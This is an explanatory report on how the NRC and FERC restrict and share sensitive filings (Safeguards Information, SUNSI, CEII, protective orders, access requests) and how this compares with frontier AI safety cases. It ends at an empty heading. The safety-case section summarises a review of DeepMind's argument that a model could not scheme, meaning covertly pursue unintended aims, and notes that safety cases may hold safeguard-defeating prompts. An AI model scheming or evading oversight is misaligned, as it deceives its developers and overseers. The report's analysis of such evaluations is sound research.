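# Protective orders and restricted access to sensitive filings in licensing proceedings, and their possible use for frontier AI safety cases

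## Why licensing proceedings need a way to share secret evidence

A protective order is a binding order that lets named people read confidential material in a proceeding and limits what they may do with it. Two US agencies that use such orders are the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors and the handling of nuclear material, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses hydroelectric dams and approves interstate gas pipelines. Companies file documents with these agencies that a saboteur or business rival could use, and the agencies keep those documents off their public websites. People who oppose or question a project can ask to read some of them, but they usually must first be vetted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Everyone else gets a redacted version.

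The arrangement exists because US law gives outsiders a right to contest certain applications, and that right is of little use to someone who cannot see the evidence. A related problem arises with frontier models, the most capable AI systems. Some developers write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, but outside reviewers cannot always see the supporting evidence.

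### Who takes part in a licensing proceeding

In a licensing proceeding, an agency decides whether a company may do something that the law forbids without permission, such as build or run a reactor. The proceeding begins when the company, called the applicant, asks for the licence and files its evidence. Section 182 of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* requires a reactor applicant to swear to its application and supply enough technical detail for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to find that the plant will adequately protect public health and safety. The NRC's staff review the filing, as does the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a standing body of experts whose report goes to the public "except to the extent that security classification prevents disclosure".

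An intervenor is a person or group that the agency admits as a party to contest or support the application. Section 189(a) obliges the Commission to grant a hearing to any person whose interest the proceeding may affect, and to admit that person as a party. In practice, a petitioner must meet two requirements, according to the NRC's *Public Involvement in Hearings*. The first is standing, meaning a property, financial or other interest that the decision could affect. The second is at least one admissible contention, which is a specific objection with factual or expert support, references to the supporting documents, and enough substance to show a genuine dispute with the applicant on a point that matters. A petitioner with no admissible contention does not become a party, and one who is admitted may argue only the contentions that were accepted, since an NRC outline of the process confines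 a contested hearing to those. For example, a group admitted on an objection about fire protection cannot also raise doubts about flooding.

The presiding officer is the judge or board that runs the hearing. At the NRC this is usually a three-member Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, with one member experienced in administrative proceedings and two with technical or other qualifications suited to the issues. The board rules on who may intervene, hears the evidence and issues an initial decision. A losing party can appeal to the Commissioners, and the federal courts can review the final order.

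A public comment period works differently from a hearing. When the NRC proposed new hearing rules in *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), it took comments from anyone, including anonymous writers, and posted them unedited. Commenters need not show an interest in the outcome or cite documents. The agency considers their comments, but they can't present evidence at a hearing or get a ruling from a judge. A presiding officer may let a non-party make a "limited appearance", an oral or written statement of position, with no further role. The NRC warned commenters to leave out confidential business information, because everything they sent would become public. A hearing is better suited to secret evidence because it has only a few named parties, and the agency can bind them to confidentiality.

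Some licences also require a hearing even if nobody asks for one. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026) explains that the Commission has traditionally held these mandatory hearings near the end of a case and has now revised them. They need no outside opponent, so the problem of giving a critic access to secrets arises mainly in contested hearings.

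NRC evidentiary hearings generally used to wait until the agency's staff had finished their technical review. Under a rule that the NRC published on 3 November 2026, which covers proceedings it announces from 3 December, hearings will begin as soon as practicable after a board admits a contention. The agency aims to finish most cases in about a year and the simplest in about six months, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) adds that the rule eliminates the hearing file that NRC staff used to provide and reduces the other participants' disclosure duties. An intervenor who needs protected documents will therefore have less time to get them and may have to ask for more of them by name.

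### Four ways to treat secret evidence

Suppose an applicant claims that its guards could hold off an armed attack until help arrives. To test this claim, a critic needs to know how many guards there are, where they stand, how fast they move and what sort of attack the applicant assumed, but the same details would help an attacker. Commercial secrets create a milder form of the problem. Test data showing how much heat a new fuel can withstand may also save a competitor years of work. In both examples, the safety claim depends on the sensitive details, so no one can set them aside and debate the rest.

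A critic also cannot take the label "confidential" on trust. When FERC revised its rules on sensitive infrastructure information, the electricity trader Powerex warned of a tendency to apply the label too widely and asked the agency to weigh protection against the due process rights of parties (FERC, *Regulations Implementing FAST Act Section 61003*, 2016). The worry is reasonable regardless of Powerex's own interest, because a company that marks too much as secret loses little and escapes some scrutiny.

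An agency that holds such evidence has four options, and each puts its costs in a different place.

| Response | Cost to the critic | Cost to the applicant | Cost to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | None: the critic can test the claim and quote the evidence | Loss of trade secrets and a greater risk of attack | Exposure to any attack that the details make easier |
| Publish a redacted version | The critic can follow the reasoning but cannot check the missing data | The work of editing, and arguments over each deletion | An account with gaps whose importance no reader can judge |
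| Share under restriction | Vetting, delay, and silence about what the documents contain | Some risk of a leak, and time spent on access disputes | Reliance on critics who cannot explain themselves fully |
| Exclude outsiders | No means of testing the claim | Little at first, though opponents will find the licence easier to distrust | Reliance on agency staff alone |

Excluding intervenors from secret evidence is an option worth taking seriously. NRC staff can read the whole application, and the agency must evaluate safety for itself whether or not anyone intervenes. If the staff missed nothing, an intervenor would add only cost and delay. The argument for giving outsiders access is that staff do miss things, and that after a year or more working through the same file with the same applicant, they are badly placed to notice an assumption they share with it. An opponent has a strong motive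 to look for such assumptions. The existence of a right to intervene doesn't show how often opponents find something important, which is an empirical question.

An agency can release more of a redacted document later, but it cannot take back what it has published. If it publishes a plant's guard schedule by mistake, for example, it can only ask the plant to change the schedule. This is a good reason to withhold first and share afterwards, and it helps explain why restricted sharing usually appears together with redaction, with a few vetted people reading the full document and the public reading the redacted one.

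Restricted sharing also limits what a campaign group can tell its own members. An expert who reads a protected file on the group's behalf may find that the group's fears were groundless or too mild, but cannot tell the members why. The members must trust their expert much as the wider public must trust the agency.

### Section 181 and "minimum impairment"

In nuclear licensing, Congress barred the NRC from simply denying parties access to secret evidence. Section 181 of the Atomic Energy Act applies general federal administrative procedure law to the NRC's actions, but for cases that involve secrets it requires the Commission to create, by regulation, "parallel procedures" that keep the information from unauthorised persons "with minimum impairment of the procedural rights which would be available if" the secret information were not involved.

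The wording requires the Commission to write rules in advance rather than leave each board to improvise. The phrase "unauthorized persons" presupposes that some people will be authorised. The test is how much the special procedure reduces the rights a party would have in an ordinary open case, such as seeing and answering the other side's evidence. If the NRC closed its protected files to every intervenor, it would keep its secrets, but the damage to intervenors' rights would be hard to call minimal. The section accepts some damage, but it does not specify how much is too much or guarantee any particular person a clearance.

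Section 181 is also limited in scope. In the NRC's compilation, it covers four categories of protected material. Two are Restricted Data (the Act's term for secret information about nuclear weapons and the production and use of nuclear material) and defence information. The others are Safeguards Information (SGI), which concerns the physical protection of nuclear plants and materials, and a class of unclassified information about atomic defence programmes. The section does not cover trade secrets, which the NRC withholds under a separate label, Sensitive Unclassified Non-Safeguards Information (SUNSI). An intervenor who wants to see a reactor designer's proprietary test results therefore has to rely on the agency's own rules and orders.

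The NRC's regulation *Special Procedures Applicable to Adjudicatory Proceedings Involving Restricted Data* (eCFR), which dates from 1976, repeats the statute's aim of preventing disclosure "with minimum impairment of procedural rights". In July 2024 Congress added a second subsection to section 181 that requires "efficient and timely reviews and proceedings". These two duties can conflict, because background checks and disputes over who needs to see what take time. A strict hearing schedule may therefore impair an intervenor's rights even if no one has refused access.

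### The withdrawals after September 2001

Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, anyone could read much of what these agencies now restrict. The NRC took its website offline that October and restored material after security review. FERC removed documents from its public files and online library if they were likely to contain detailed specifications of critical infrastructure. It told people who wanted them to apply under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the general statute on access to federal records.

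FOIA requests had little chance of success because, as FERC later acknowledged, the law would typically exempt such information from mandatory disclosure. A landowner beside a planned pipeline had no better chance than a stranger. FOIA's design also suits this purpose badly, since the government can hardly refuse one requester a document it has already released to another. In 2003 FERC therefore issued a rule that let people with a legitimate need receive what it now calls Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII) without the agency publishing it.

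By 2016 companies and others were filing more than 7,000 documents a year under that heading, while FERC received about 200 requests for access. The requesters included utilities, pipeline companies, academics, landowners and public interest groups. There may have been far fewer requests than documents because most of the documents interest nobody outside the industry, because having to apply discourages people from asking, or because one request can cover many documents.

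### What a frontier AI safety case may contain

A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy in a given setting, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), a paper by researchers at the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, City St George's, University of London, and SaferAI. Other safety-critical industries used safety cases before they were used in AI. A frontier AI safety case makes this argument for one of the most capable AI models of its time.

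The review gives a fair idea of how much an outsider can assess without confidential access. It examined a safety case that Google DeepMind published in 2025 for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend) because it lacked the necessary stealth and awareness of its own situation. Six reviewers spent about a day a week on the document for three months and found weaknesses in its reasoning. For instance, DeepMind had assumed that a human employee under ordinary oversight could not cause severe harm, so an AI would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers pointed to the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, when one faulty software update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines without any stealth.

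The reviewers did much less well with the evidence. They could not establish whether the claim covered only the language model or also the tools and memory around it, or which of Google's roughly 185,000 employees would use the system. DeepMind had not published the hazard analyses that engineers would expect to support such a case, and the reviewers, like any reader outside the company, could not tell whether those analyses were secret or did not exist.

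A fuller safety case could contain several kinds of material that a developer would hesitate to publish. Results of dangerous-capability tests might show how much a model helped with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, which could guide someone who wanted that help. If the case described weaknesses in the model's safeguards and the prompts that defeated them, readers could use those prompts to bypass the safeguards until the developer fixed the weaknesses. Details of how the developer protects the model's weights, the numerical values learned in training that make the model work, would be useful to someone trying to steal them. Training methods are closer to a fuel supplier's trade secrets, and competitors would pay for them. Yet a critic may need any of this material, because it is hard to judge a claim that the safeguards withstood testing, or that the model lacks some ability, without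 knowing what the testers tried and how hard they worked to draw the ability out.

As of November 2026, no US law requires a company to get a licence for a frontier model, so there is no application to contest, no licensing board, and no hearing in which a critic could intervene. Section 181 limits how far secrecy can restrict the rights that a party to a nuclear case already has. An outside critic of an AI developer has no such rights, and sees unpublished safety evidence largely on terms the developer agrees to.

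## Deciding what to withhold and what to publish

An applicant for a nuclear or energy licence also makes the first decision about what outsiders may read, but the agency can overrule it. The applicant marks the passages it wants to keep from the public, explains why, and files both full and redacted versions of the document. The agency then accepts the redactions, rejects them, or leaves the matter undecided until someone asks to see the redacted passages.

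The required explanation depends on the category. The NRC has SGI and SUNSI, while FERC has CEII and "privileged material", its term for other confidential filings. All four depend on FOIA, under which a federal agency must release a record on request unless one of nine exemptions applies. If a document fits none of the exemptions, labeling it confidential gives little protection, because anyone could obtain it by asking.

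### Safeguards Information

Congress defined SGI in 1980 by adding section 147 to the Atomic Energy Act. The section covers a company's detailed measures for protecting nuclear material and the location of certain equipment vital to a plant's safety. A detail qualifies only if disclosing it would be likely to seriously harm public safety or national security by making theft, diversion or sabotage significantly more likely. The section also requires the NRC to impose only as much secrecy as is needed to protect public safety and national security.

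The NRC's detailed rules are in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Section 73.2 defines SGI in much the same words as the statute, and section 73.21 requires anyone who acquires SGI to protect it. Section 73.22 lists what counts as SGI at a reactor, including security plans, alarm layouts, and the size and arrival times of the armed response. Section 73.23 sets lighter handling rules for some holders of radioactive material. The number and positions of a plant's guards would therefore be SGI, but the fact that it has armed guards would not.

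A document is SGI because of what it contains, whether or not anyone has asked the NRC to protect it. An authorised person at the company or the NRC decides that the contents fit the definition and puts a name and date on the first page. The company swears no affidavit, and no one weighs the public's interest in reading the document. The marking has no expiry date and comes off only when the contents no longer fit the definition.

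Some of these rules may soon change. NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed broadly revising security rules, including those on handling SGI, and took comments until 27 July 2026. Its stated purpose was to reduce burdens on industry while keeping plants adequately secure. The NRC can change how people must store and mark SGI, but only Congress can amend section 147.

### SUNSI and the affidavit

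SUNSI is an administrative label with no legal test of its own. In December 2021 the NRC's staff asked the Commissioners to replace it with a government-wide label, Controlled Unclassified Information. According to Mondaq's *SUNSI You Later*, the change would not have affected what people could request, and the staff chose not to change the marks that companies use because they feared causing confusion.

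Section 2.390 of the NRC's rules contains the test for withholding an applicant's commercial information (eCFR, *Public inspections, exemptions, requests for withholding*, as of July 2026). The section begins with a presumption that the NRC will publish its final licensing records, then lists exceptions that closely follow FOIA's exemptions.

An applicant must ask for confidentiality when it files the document. It must mark the first page and every later page with confidential content, and state the ground for each deletion, such as "trade secret". If it forgets the marks, the NRC may put the document online and has no duty to look for secrets first. This gives applicants a reason to mark too much.

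The request must also come with an affidavit, a sworn statement that:

- identifies the document and the location of every passage the company wants to withhold;
- gives the official position of the person swearing it;
- states the legal basis for withholding;
- describes the specific harm that publication would cause.

For a company, an officer or senior manager assigned to review the information must sign the affidavit. The owner of the information signs even if someone else files it. For example, if a utility submits a fuel supplier's test data, the supplier must swear that the data are confidential. A named person therefore swears to each claim, although that person usually works for the company that benefits from it. The NRC can waive the affidavit requirement, which does not apply to personal privacy information.

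The NRC then decides whether the information is a trade secret or otherwise confidential. It considers whether the owner has kept the information in confidence, whether owners customarily keep that type of information in confidence, whether the NRC received it in confidence, and whether it is available in public sources. Unless the company volunteered the information, the custom must also have a rational basis.

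Information that passes this test may still become public. The NRC must weigh the public's right to understand the basis and effects of its decision against the company's demonstrated concern for its competitive position. A federal appeals court upheld an earlier version of this balancing in 1977, after the reactor maker Westinghouse challenged it.

If the NRC rejects a company's request to withhold a document, it explains why and says when it will publish the document. The company may ask to withdraw the document from consideration, but the NRC will not return one that forms part of the basis for an official decision or that someone has requested under FOIA. An applicant therefore can't use a report to get a licence and then withdraw it to keep it secret. If the NRC agrees to withhold a document from the public, it can still order the company to show it to the parties under a protective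 order.

Section 2.390 treats correspondence about a plant's physical protection, such as a letter about its fences, as commercial or financial information if it is neither SGI nor classified. The label is an odd fit, but it brings the correspondence under a FOIA exemption.

### CEII and privileged filings

FERC's current CEII rules come from the Fixing America's Surface Transportation (FAST) Act of December 2015. The act added section 215A to the Federal Power Act and required FERC to set criteria for designating sensitive information about the electricity system. FERC did so a year later in Order No. 833.

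CEII combines two overlapping definitions, which FERC's *Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII)* sets out. The older one, critical *energy* infrastructure information, covers specific engineering, vulnerability or detailed design information about existing or proposed infrastructure. The information must meet four conditions:

- it relates details about producing, moving or distributing energy;
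- it could be useful to someone planning an attack;
- FOIA exempts it from mandatory disclosure;
- it does more than give the infrastructure's general location.

The newer definition, critical *electric* infrastructure information, covers unclassified information about parts of the bulk-power system (broadly, large generators and high-voltage lines) whose loss would harm national security, economic security, or public health or safety. Information qualifies only if FERC or the Secretary of Energy designates it. The newer definition also includes everything that meets the older one, so it covers information about gas pipelines. In Order No. 833, FERC explained that an attacker could disrupt the electricity supply by cutting the pipelines that feed power stations.

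In the order's example, people probably already know where a working transformer is, but they may not know where a company stores its spare, so the spare's location may be CEII. The filer would have to explain why that location is not already public.

A filer must justify CEII treatment and say how long it should last. It must label the relevant pages "DO NOT RELEASE", separate the sensitive parts where feasible, and submit a redacted version where practicable. FERC then withholds the full document from the public without ruling on the claim. The CEII Coordinator decides what fits the definition, under the authority described in eCFR's *Delegations to the Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII) Coordinator*. The Coordinator generally does not examine a claim until someone requests the document or FERC considers releasing it.

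The Hydropower Reform Coalition, an alliance of river conservation groups, asked FERC to let the public seek a review of a CEII claim as soon as a document was filed. It also asked for a public cover letter with each filing, describing the facility and the type of document. FERC refused to create the review procedure because reviewing claims on arrival would overburden its staff, and because anyone could already request access. It left document descriptions to its filing guidelines. As a result, an outsider usually has to request a document to find out whether FERC agrees that it is sensitive.

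The time limit on CEII also doesn't make documents public automatically. Section 215A limits a designation to five years unless FERC or the Energy Department renews it. Pipeline companies wanted protection for as long as a pipeline operates, but FERC rejected this because the statute requires a specific decision to renew. Even so, FERC keeps documents non-public after five years until it decides to release them, and it usually has no reason to decide unless someone asks.

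Privileged material is any other information that a filer says FOIA exempts, such as contract prices. FERC's *Requests for privileged treatment for documents submitted to the Commission* requires a justification, markings and a redacted version, but has no equivalent of the NRC's sworn affidavit or four factors. As with CEII, FERC can keep a document nonpublic without deciding whether the claim is valid. If outsiders have a right to intervene, the filer must normally include a proposed protective agreement with the filing, so that the terms of access are ready before anyone asks to see the document.

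### The categories compared

| Category | Who decides | What the filer or agency must show | How long it lasts | How an outsider challenges it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGI | An authorised person at the company or the NRC | The contents fit section 147 and the NRC's definition | Until the contents no longer fit | FOIA request, then federal court |
| SUNSI (commercial information) | The company claims; the NRC decides | An affidavit and the four factors, followed by a balancing of interests | No fixed limit | FOIA request, then federal court |
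| CEII | The filer claims; the CEII Coordinator decides, usually after a request | The contents fit one of the two definitions | Up to five years, renewable; closed after that until FERC acts | CEII or FOIA request, appeal to FERC's General Counsel, then federal court |
| Privileged material | The filer claims; FERC decides if the question arises | A FOIA exemption applies | No fixed limit | FOIA request, then federal court |

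FERC also gives filers a chance to defend their claims. If someone requests CEII, the filer has at least five business days to comment, and FERC must give the filer five business days' notice before releasing the document. A filer that loses has five business days to file a notice of appeal and 20 business days from the decision to submit its arguments. A requester who is denied access also has 20 business days to appeal. The General Counsel normally decides within another 20 business days.

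### Milner, Argus Leader and the FOIA exemptions

Exemption 3 of FOIA, which covers information that another statute requires an agency to withhold, protects SGI. Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information, protects commercial SUNSI and most privileged filings. Exemption 3 has also protected CEII since the FAST Act. Before the Act, CEII's legal protection was less secure, especially after a 2011 Supreme Court decision.

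That decision, *Milner v. Department of the Navy*, concerned a naval base in Washington State that stored weapons and explosives. Glen Milner, a local resident, asked for maps and data showing how far the effects of an accidental explosion might reach. The Navy refused under Exemption 2, which protects records "related solely to the internal personnel rules and practices of an agency". For decades, many courts had let agencies use this wording to withhold material that might help someone break the law or defeat security measures. The Supreme Court held by eight votes to one that "personnel" refers to matters such as hiring, pay and discipline, which the explosion maps did not concern.

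*Milner* did not affect SGI, because section 147 already protected it. But FERC had relied partly on Exemption 2 since its first rule, *Critical Energy Infrastructure Information* (2003). After *Milner*, it had to rely on Exemption 4 or on Exemption 7, which protects certain law enforcement records, including those whose release could endanger someone's life. In 2014 a federal appeals court let a border water agency use Exemption 7 to withhold maps of the areas that would flood if certain dams failed. However, to withhold an engineering drawing this way, an agency still had to show that it had compiled the drawing for law enforcement purposes. The FAST Act removed this difficulty by exempting CEII directly. It also prevented state and local authorities from releasing CEII under their own disclosure laws.

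*Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) made Exemption 4 easier to satisfy. A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much individual shops received in food stamp payments. Most lower courts had treated information that a company was required to give the government as confidential only if its release was likely to cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test and held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The Court did not decide whether the promise is essential. The Energy Department's CEII rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), now defines confidential business information as information that its owner "customarily and actually" treats as private.

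The NRC's rules moved the same way. Section 2.390 used to contain a fifth factor, whether publication was likely to cause substantial harm to the owner's competitive position. In November 2025 the NRC removed a provision on confidential information from that section, effective immediately, through Federal Register's *Streamlining Select Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2025). Morgan Lewis' *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice* (2025) describes this as part of a removal of rules that conflicted with statutes or duplicated them. The four remaining factors are mostly about how the owner and others treat the information, which is easier for a company to prove than likely competitive harm.

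Harm still matters. The affidavit the NRC requires must describe it, and the NRC must weigh the company's competitive concern against the public's right to know. A 2016 amendment to FOIA also bars an agency from withholding a record unless it reasonably foresees harm to an interest that the exemption protects, or another law forbids disclosure. In *Seife v. Food and Drug Administration* (2022), a federal appeals court held that for Exemption 4 this means harm to the company's commercial or financial interests. An outsider can therefore still argue that a company's secret is too trivial to protect, but can no longer use what was once the main test for that argument.

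### What a redacted page reveals

Westinghouse's technical reports to the NRC are a useful example of systematic redaction. The company puts square brackets around proprietary passages and adds small letters that refer to the reasons for withholding them given in its affidavit. For instance, one letter means the passage reveals the distinctive features of a process, and another means it contains supporting test data. The public version keeps the brackets and letters but omits the bracketed text.

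Suppose a page in this style states that the highest temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel in an accident would be "[ ]", which is below the limit of 2,200°F. The limit is public because it is in the NRC's regulations. A reader can see which quantity the company calculated, which limit it applied and what it concluded. If the next page has a table with only its numbers removed, the reader can also see which accidents the company considered and may notice if it left one out.

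The reader cannot tell whether the redacted temperature is 1,500°F or 2,190°F. A small error in the calculation would hardly matter at 1,500°F, but at 2,190°F it could put the fuel over the limit. The reader also cannot check whether the company tested its method under conditions like those in the accident. With this kind of redaction, outsiders can look for gaps in the reasoning but cannot judge the margin of safety.

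A visible gap at least shows that the missing material exists. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case could not establish whether its hazard analyses existed.

Careless redaction can also reveal the withheld information. If the same report mentioned elsewhere that the temperature was 300 degrees below the limit, anyone could work out the missing number. FERC therefore has filers separate both CEII and information that someone could reasonably use to reveal it. The electricity trader Powerex asked whether this would make every study based on CEII secret. FERC answered that a study that uses CEII without containing or disclosing it is not automatically protected, unless a reader could reasonably be expected to recover the CEII from it.

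### Too many marks and too few

Companies have little to lose by marking too much information as sensitive. In the Order No. 833 proceeding, the utility Arizona Public Service and a western advisory body on electricity asked FERC for clearer criteria to stop filers from designating too much information as CEII. FERC replied that its definitions were adequate.

FERC's figures suggest that it checks few of these marks. It receives about 200 access requests a year, compared with more than 7,000 CEII filings. If each request concerned one document, requests would prompt a review of less than 3% of filings, though the true share could be higher. The figures don't measure how many marks are wrong, since an unreviewed mark may still be correct.

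Other federal agencies had similar weaknesses. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that 26 agencies used 56 different labels for sensitive but unclassified information. Most of the agencies did not control which employees could apply the labels, train those employees to apply them, or regularly review how they were applied. The survey is old and did not measure how many documents were mislabeled, but mistakes would be easy to make and hard to find under these conditions.

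In one NRC case, excessive secrecy hid the existence of a proceeding as well as the evidence. In 2004 the agency closed its files on two companies that made fuel for Navy reactors, after the Energy Department's naval reactors office objected to some of the information on the NRC's website. The Associated Press reported in 2007 that the NRC had removed more than 1,740 documents from its public archive. In March 2006 one of the companies, Nuclear Fuel Services in Tennessee, spilled about 35 litres of highly enriched uranium solution, which could have started an uncontrolled nuclear reaction. The NRC later changed the plant's licence and gave the public 20 days to request a hearing. But the notice was in a document that the public could not see, *The New York Times* reported, and nobody requested a hearing.

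Agencies also mark too little information as sensitive. In 2014 the Energy Department's inspector general found that a FERC analysis of weaknesses in the power grid should have been classified from the start. By then *The Wall Street Journal* had reported its main conclusion, that the loss of nine of the country's roughly 55,000 substations could cause a nationwide blackout. This case helps explain why agency staff might prefer to err towards secrecy.

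### When harmless facts combine

The usual defence of broad withholding is that an attacker can combine facts that are harmless separately. One document might give a substation's transformer model, another the delivery time for a replacement, and a third the hospitals the substation supplies. Together they would help an attacker choose a target. Courts have long accepted this argument in national security cases, where it is known as the mosaic theory.

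In 2016, electricity trade associations told the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) that a filer may not be able to explain in advance why one piece of information is dangerous, because the danger may come from combining it with other information. They wanted FERC to presume that all information about compliance with its grid reliability standards was critical energy/electric infrastructure information (CEII). FERC refused because such a rule could make all infrastructure information secret, whether critical or not. Filers could still seek protection for specific compliance information if they justified it.

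FERC was right to ask for a justification. Almost any fact could be part of some harmful combination, so the theory alone can't tell an agency what to publish. A filer's claim is easier to test if the filer has to name the other facts, show that an attacker could obtain them, and explain what the combination would reveal. The filer may have to give this explanation to the agency confidentially, since a public list of the facts would help an attacker combine them. Some risk remains because nobody can foresee every combination.

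In practice FERC later moved closer to the associations' position. In September 2020 its staff and the staff of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which enforces the grid standards, announced that the corporation would request CEII treatment for its entire filing on each violation of the cybersecurity standards, including the name of the company at fault. The staff were concerned that these filings could help someone plan an attack. As a result, customers can no longer learn from the filings whether their own utility has broken the rules.

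## Requesting protected information at the NRC

A person who wants to contest a nuclear licence may need protected documents before becoming a party to the case. The NRC admits only petitioners who raise a specific, supported contention, and someone who suspects an error in a withheld accident analysis can't specify the error without reading the analysis. If access came only with party status, a company could defeat many objections by filing the relevant pages as confidential.

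The NRC adopted a procedure for this problem in February 2008, shortly after companies began filing the first applications for new reactors in decades. The NRC authorised its Secretary, who manages the Commission's official papers, to issue orders that let possible intervenors request SUNSI or SGI before they file contentions (section 2.307(c) of the NRC's rules). The Secretary attaches the order to the notice of the opportunity to request a hearing, so the time for requesting access starts on the day the notice appears.

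A good example is the order in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Louisiana Energy Services, LLC, dba Urenco USA; National Enrichment Facility* (2025), a notice about a uranium enrichment plant near Eunice, New Mexico. Urenco already had permission to enrich uranium to just under 10% uranium-235 in its production systems. It wanted to raise the limit in its recycling and support systems from 5.5% to the same level, and to drop some temporary controls on components that had touched the more enriched material. The change matters for safety because uranium that is more enriched can sustain a chain reaction in smaller quantities.

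Urenco withheld from the public its description of the proposed changes, along with the marked-up and revised versions of its integrated safety analysis summary, which covers the accidents that could happen at the plant and what prevents them. An outsider could read the cover letter, Urenco's affidavit, marked-up pages from a separate safety report, some environmental information and a redacted copy of the staff's evaluation of the earlier request. A critic could learn roughly what Urenco wanted to do from these papers, but would have to request the accident analysis to challenge it.

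### What a request must show

Anyone who intends to seek party status can request access by sending a letter to the Secretary, with a copy to the NRC's lawyers. The letter must identify the licensing action, give the requester's name and address, and describe the interest that the action could harm. For SUNSI, it must also explain why the requester needs the information to participate meaningfully in the case, including why the public versions are not enough to support a contention.

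Suppose Urenco's public pages gave the new enrichment limit but left out how much uranium each recycling vessel could hold. A neighbour of the plant might write that her expert can't check the risk of a chain reaction without those quantities. This request is better than asking for "all withheld documents", because it connects a particular gap in the public record to an objection she might raise. She does not have to show that the vessels are unsafe, which she couldn't do without the numbers.

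The NRC's staff then have ten days to decide whether there is a reasonable basis to believe that the requester is likely to establish standing, and whether the requester has a legitimate need for the SUNSI. The finding on standing is only a prediction, and the presiding officer still rules on standing when the requester petitions for a hearing. The standing check is meant to stop people with no stake in the case from using the procedure to collect confidential documents.

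Giving this decision to the staff creates a conflict. They are reviewing the application and may later argue that the requester's contention is inadmissible, an argument they would not have to make if they refused access. But the staff know the documents and can answer quickly, whereas a judge would first have to learn what is in them. The order addresses the conflict by letting the requester challenge a refusal before a judge.

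### The stricter test for Safeguards Information

SGI, the information about a plant's physical protection, is harder to obtain. The requester must show a need to know, a term that section 73.2 of the NRC's rules defines separately for hearings. The information must be necessary for the requester to propose or argue a specific contention, and the requester must have the knowledge, skill, training or education to use it effectively. A lawyer or a campaign group can meet the second requirement by relying on a qualified expert.

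The order warns that broad requests for SGI are unlikely to meet the test, so a request for a plant's entire security plan would probably fail. A former guard commander would have a better chance if he asked only for the assumed response times at one building, to argue that the guards would arrive too late. The order also allows the staff to redact a document before releasing it, so a successful requester sees only the parts he needs to know.

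This test is hard for an outsider to meet because only the company and the staff know which pages matter. The outsider has to guess from the public record which withheld facts would support a contention, and the order applies the same scrutiny at this stage as it would after a judge had admitted the contention. The argument for a strict test is that each additional reader makes a leak more likely, and that a loose test would let a requester search security plans for flaws. How far an intervenor may look beyond an exact document has been disputed, notably in the Catawba reactor case in South Carolina.

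The requester must name everyone who would read the SGI, including consultants and assistants, and justify access for each of them. Each person must also provide:

- a completed federal questionnaire, Form SF-85, submitted through a secure government website;
- a fingerprint card signed in original ink;
- a fee, which was $369 per person in January 2025.

A requester must submit the forms and fees at the outset, but the NRC staff start the background checks only after finding that the requester likely has standing and has a need to know. A lawyer and two experts would therefore pay $1,107 before learning whether any of them could see a document. The NRC returns incomplete packages unprocessed.

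The fingerprints go to the FBI for a criminal history check, which section 149 of the Atomic Energy Act requires. The background check also covers employment, education and references. The NRC's Office of Administration uses the results to decide whether the person is "trustworthy and reliable". Under the NRC's definition, this means the person's judgement, character and performance are dependable enough that giving the person SGI would not create an unreasonable risk to public safety or national security. The office considers the person's whole record, and the definition doesn't make a conviction an automatic bar.

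Section 73.59 exempts some people, such as certain government officials, from the background check, but they must still show a need to know. Whether a person can be trusted is therefore a separate question from whether they need a particular document, and a long security career does not establish that need.

The NRC's rules require an approved reader to keep SGI documents in a locked security container when nobody is attending them, and to use a computer that is not connected to an open network. The staff may inspect these arrangements before releasing anything. A reader without these facilities can instead view the SGI at an approved location, which is cheaper but slower, because the reader must travel there each time a new question comes up.

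### Non-disclosure terms and appeals

When the staff approve a request, they tell the requester in writing how to obtain the documents and on what conditions. The usual conditions are a protective order and a non-disclosure agreement or affidavit, which each reader must sign. The staff draft the agreement and ask the presiding officer to issue the protective order. If the NRC has not yet appointed a presiding officer, the staff ask the Chief Administrative Judge, who heads the panel from which the NRC draws its licensing boards. Readers have three days after the ruling on the protective order to submit their signed agreements, and under the target schedule they receive the documents by the same date.

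If the staff refuse access because they doubt the requester's standing or need, the requester has five days to challenge the decision before the presiding officer or another judge. The staff need only state their reasons briefly, so the requester may have little to respond to. If the challenge fails, the requester can appeal to the Commission under section 2.311 of the NRC's rules without waiting for the case to end. This matters because someone who never gets the documents may never become a party, and would then have no final decision to appeal.

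A finding that someone is not trustworthy or reliable has a separate review process. Before making the finding final, the Office of Administration must show the person the records it considered and let them correct or explain those records, such as a mistaken criminal record. After a final refusal, the person has 15 days to request a review by an officer who is not hearing the licensing case. Under section 2.336, the officer may reverse the refusal only for abuse of discretion, so showing that another official might reasonably have approved the person is not enough.

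A party may also challenge the staff's decision to release SUNSI if the release would harm an interest "independent of the proceeding", and must do so within five days. A fuel company could object that it would lose a trade secret, but not merely that its opponent would be better informed. The order gives the applicant no similar right to challenge a release of SGI, and under section 2.311 only the staff can appeal such a release to the Commission.

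Any of these challenges may delay the requester, because filing one replaces the order's target schedule with the ordinary process for disputes about access. An applicant could therefore delay the release of SUNSI somewhat with a weak objection, although the deadline for contentions based on the SUNSI would also move back.

### The calendar of the Urenco case

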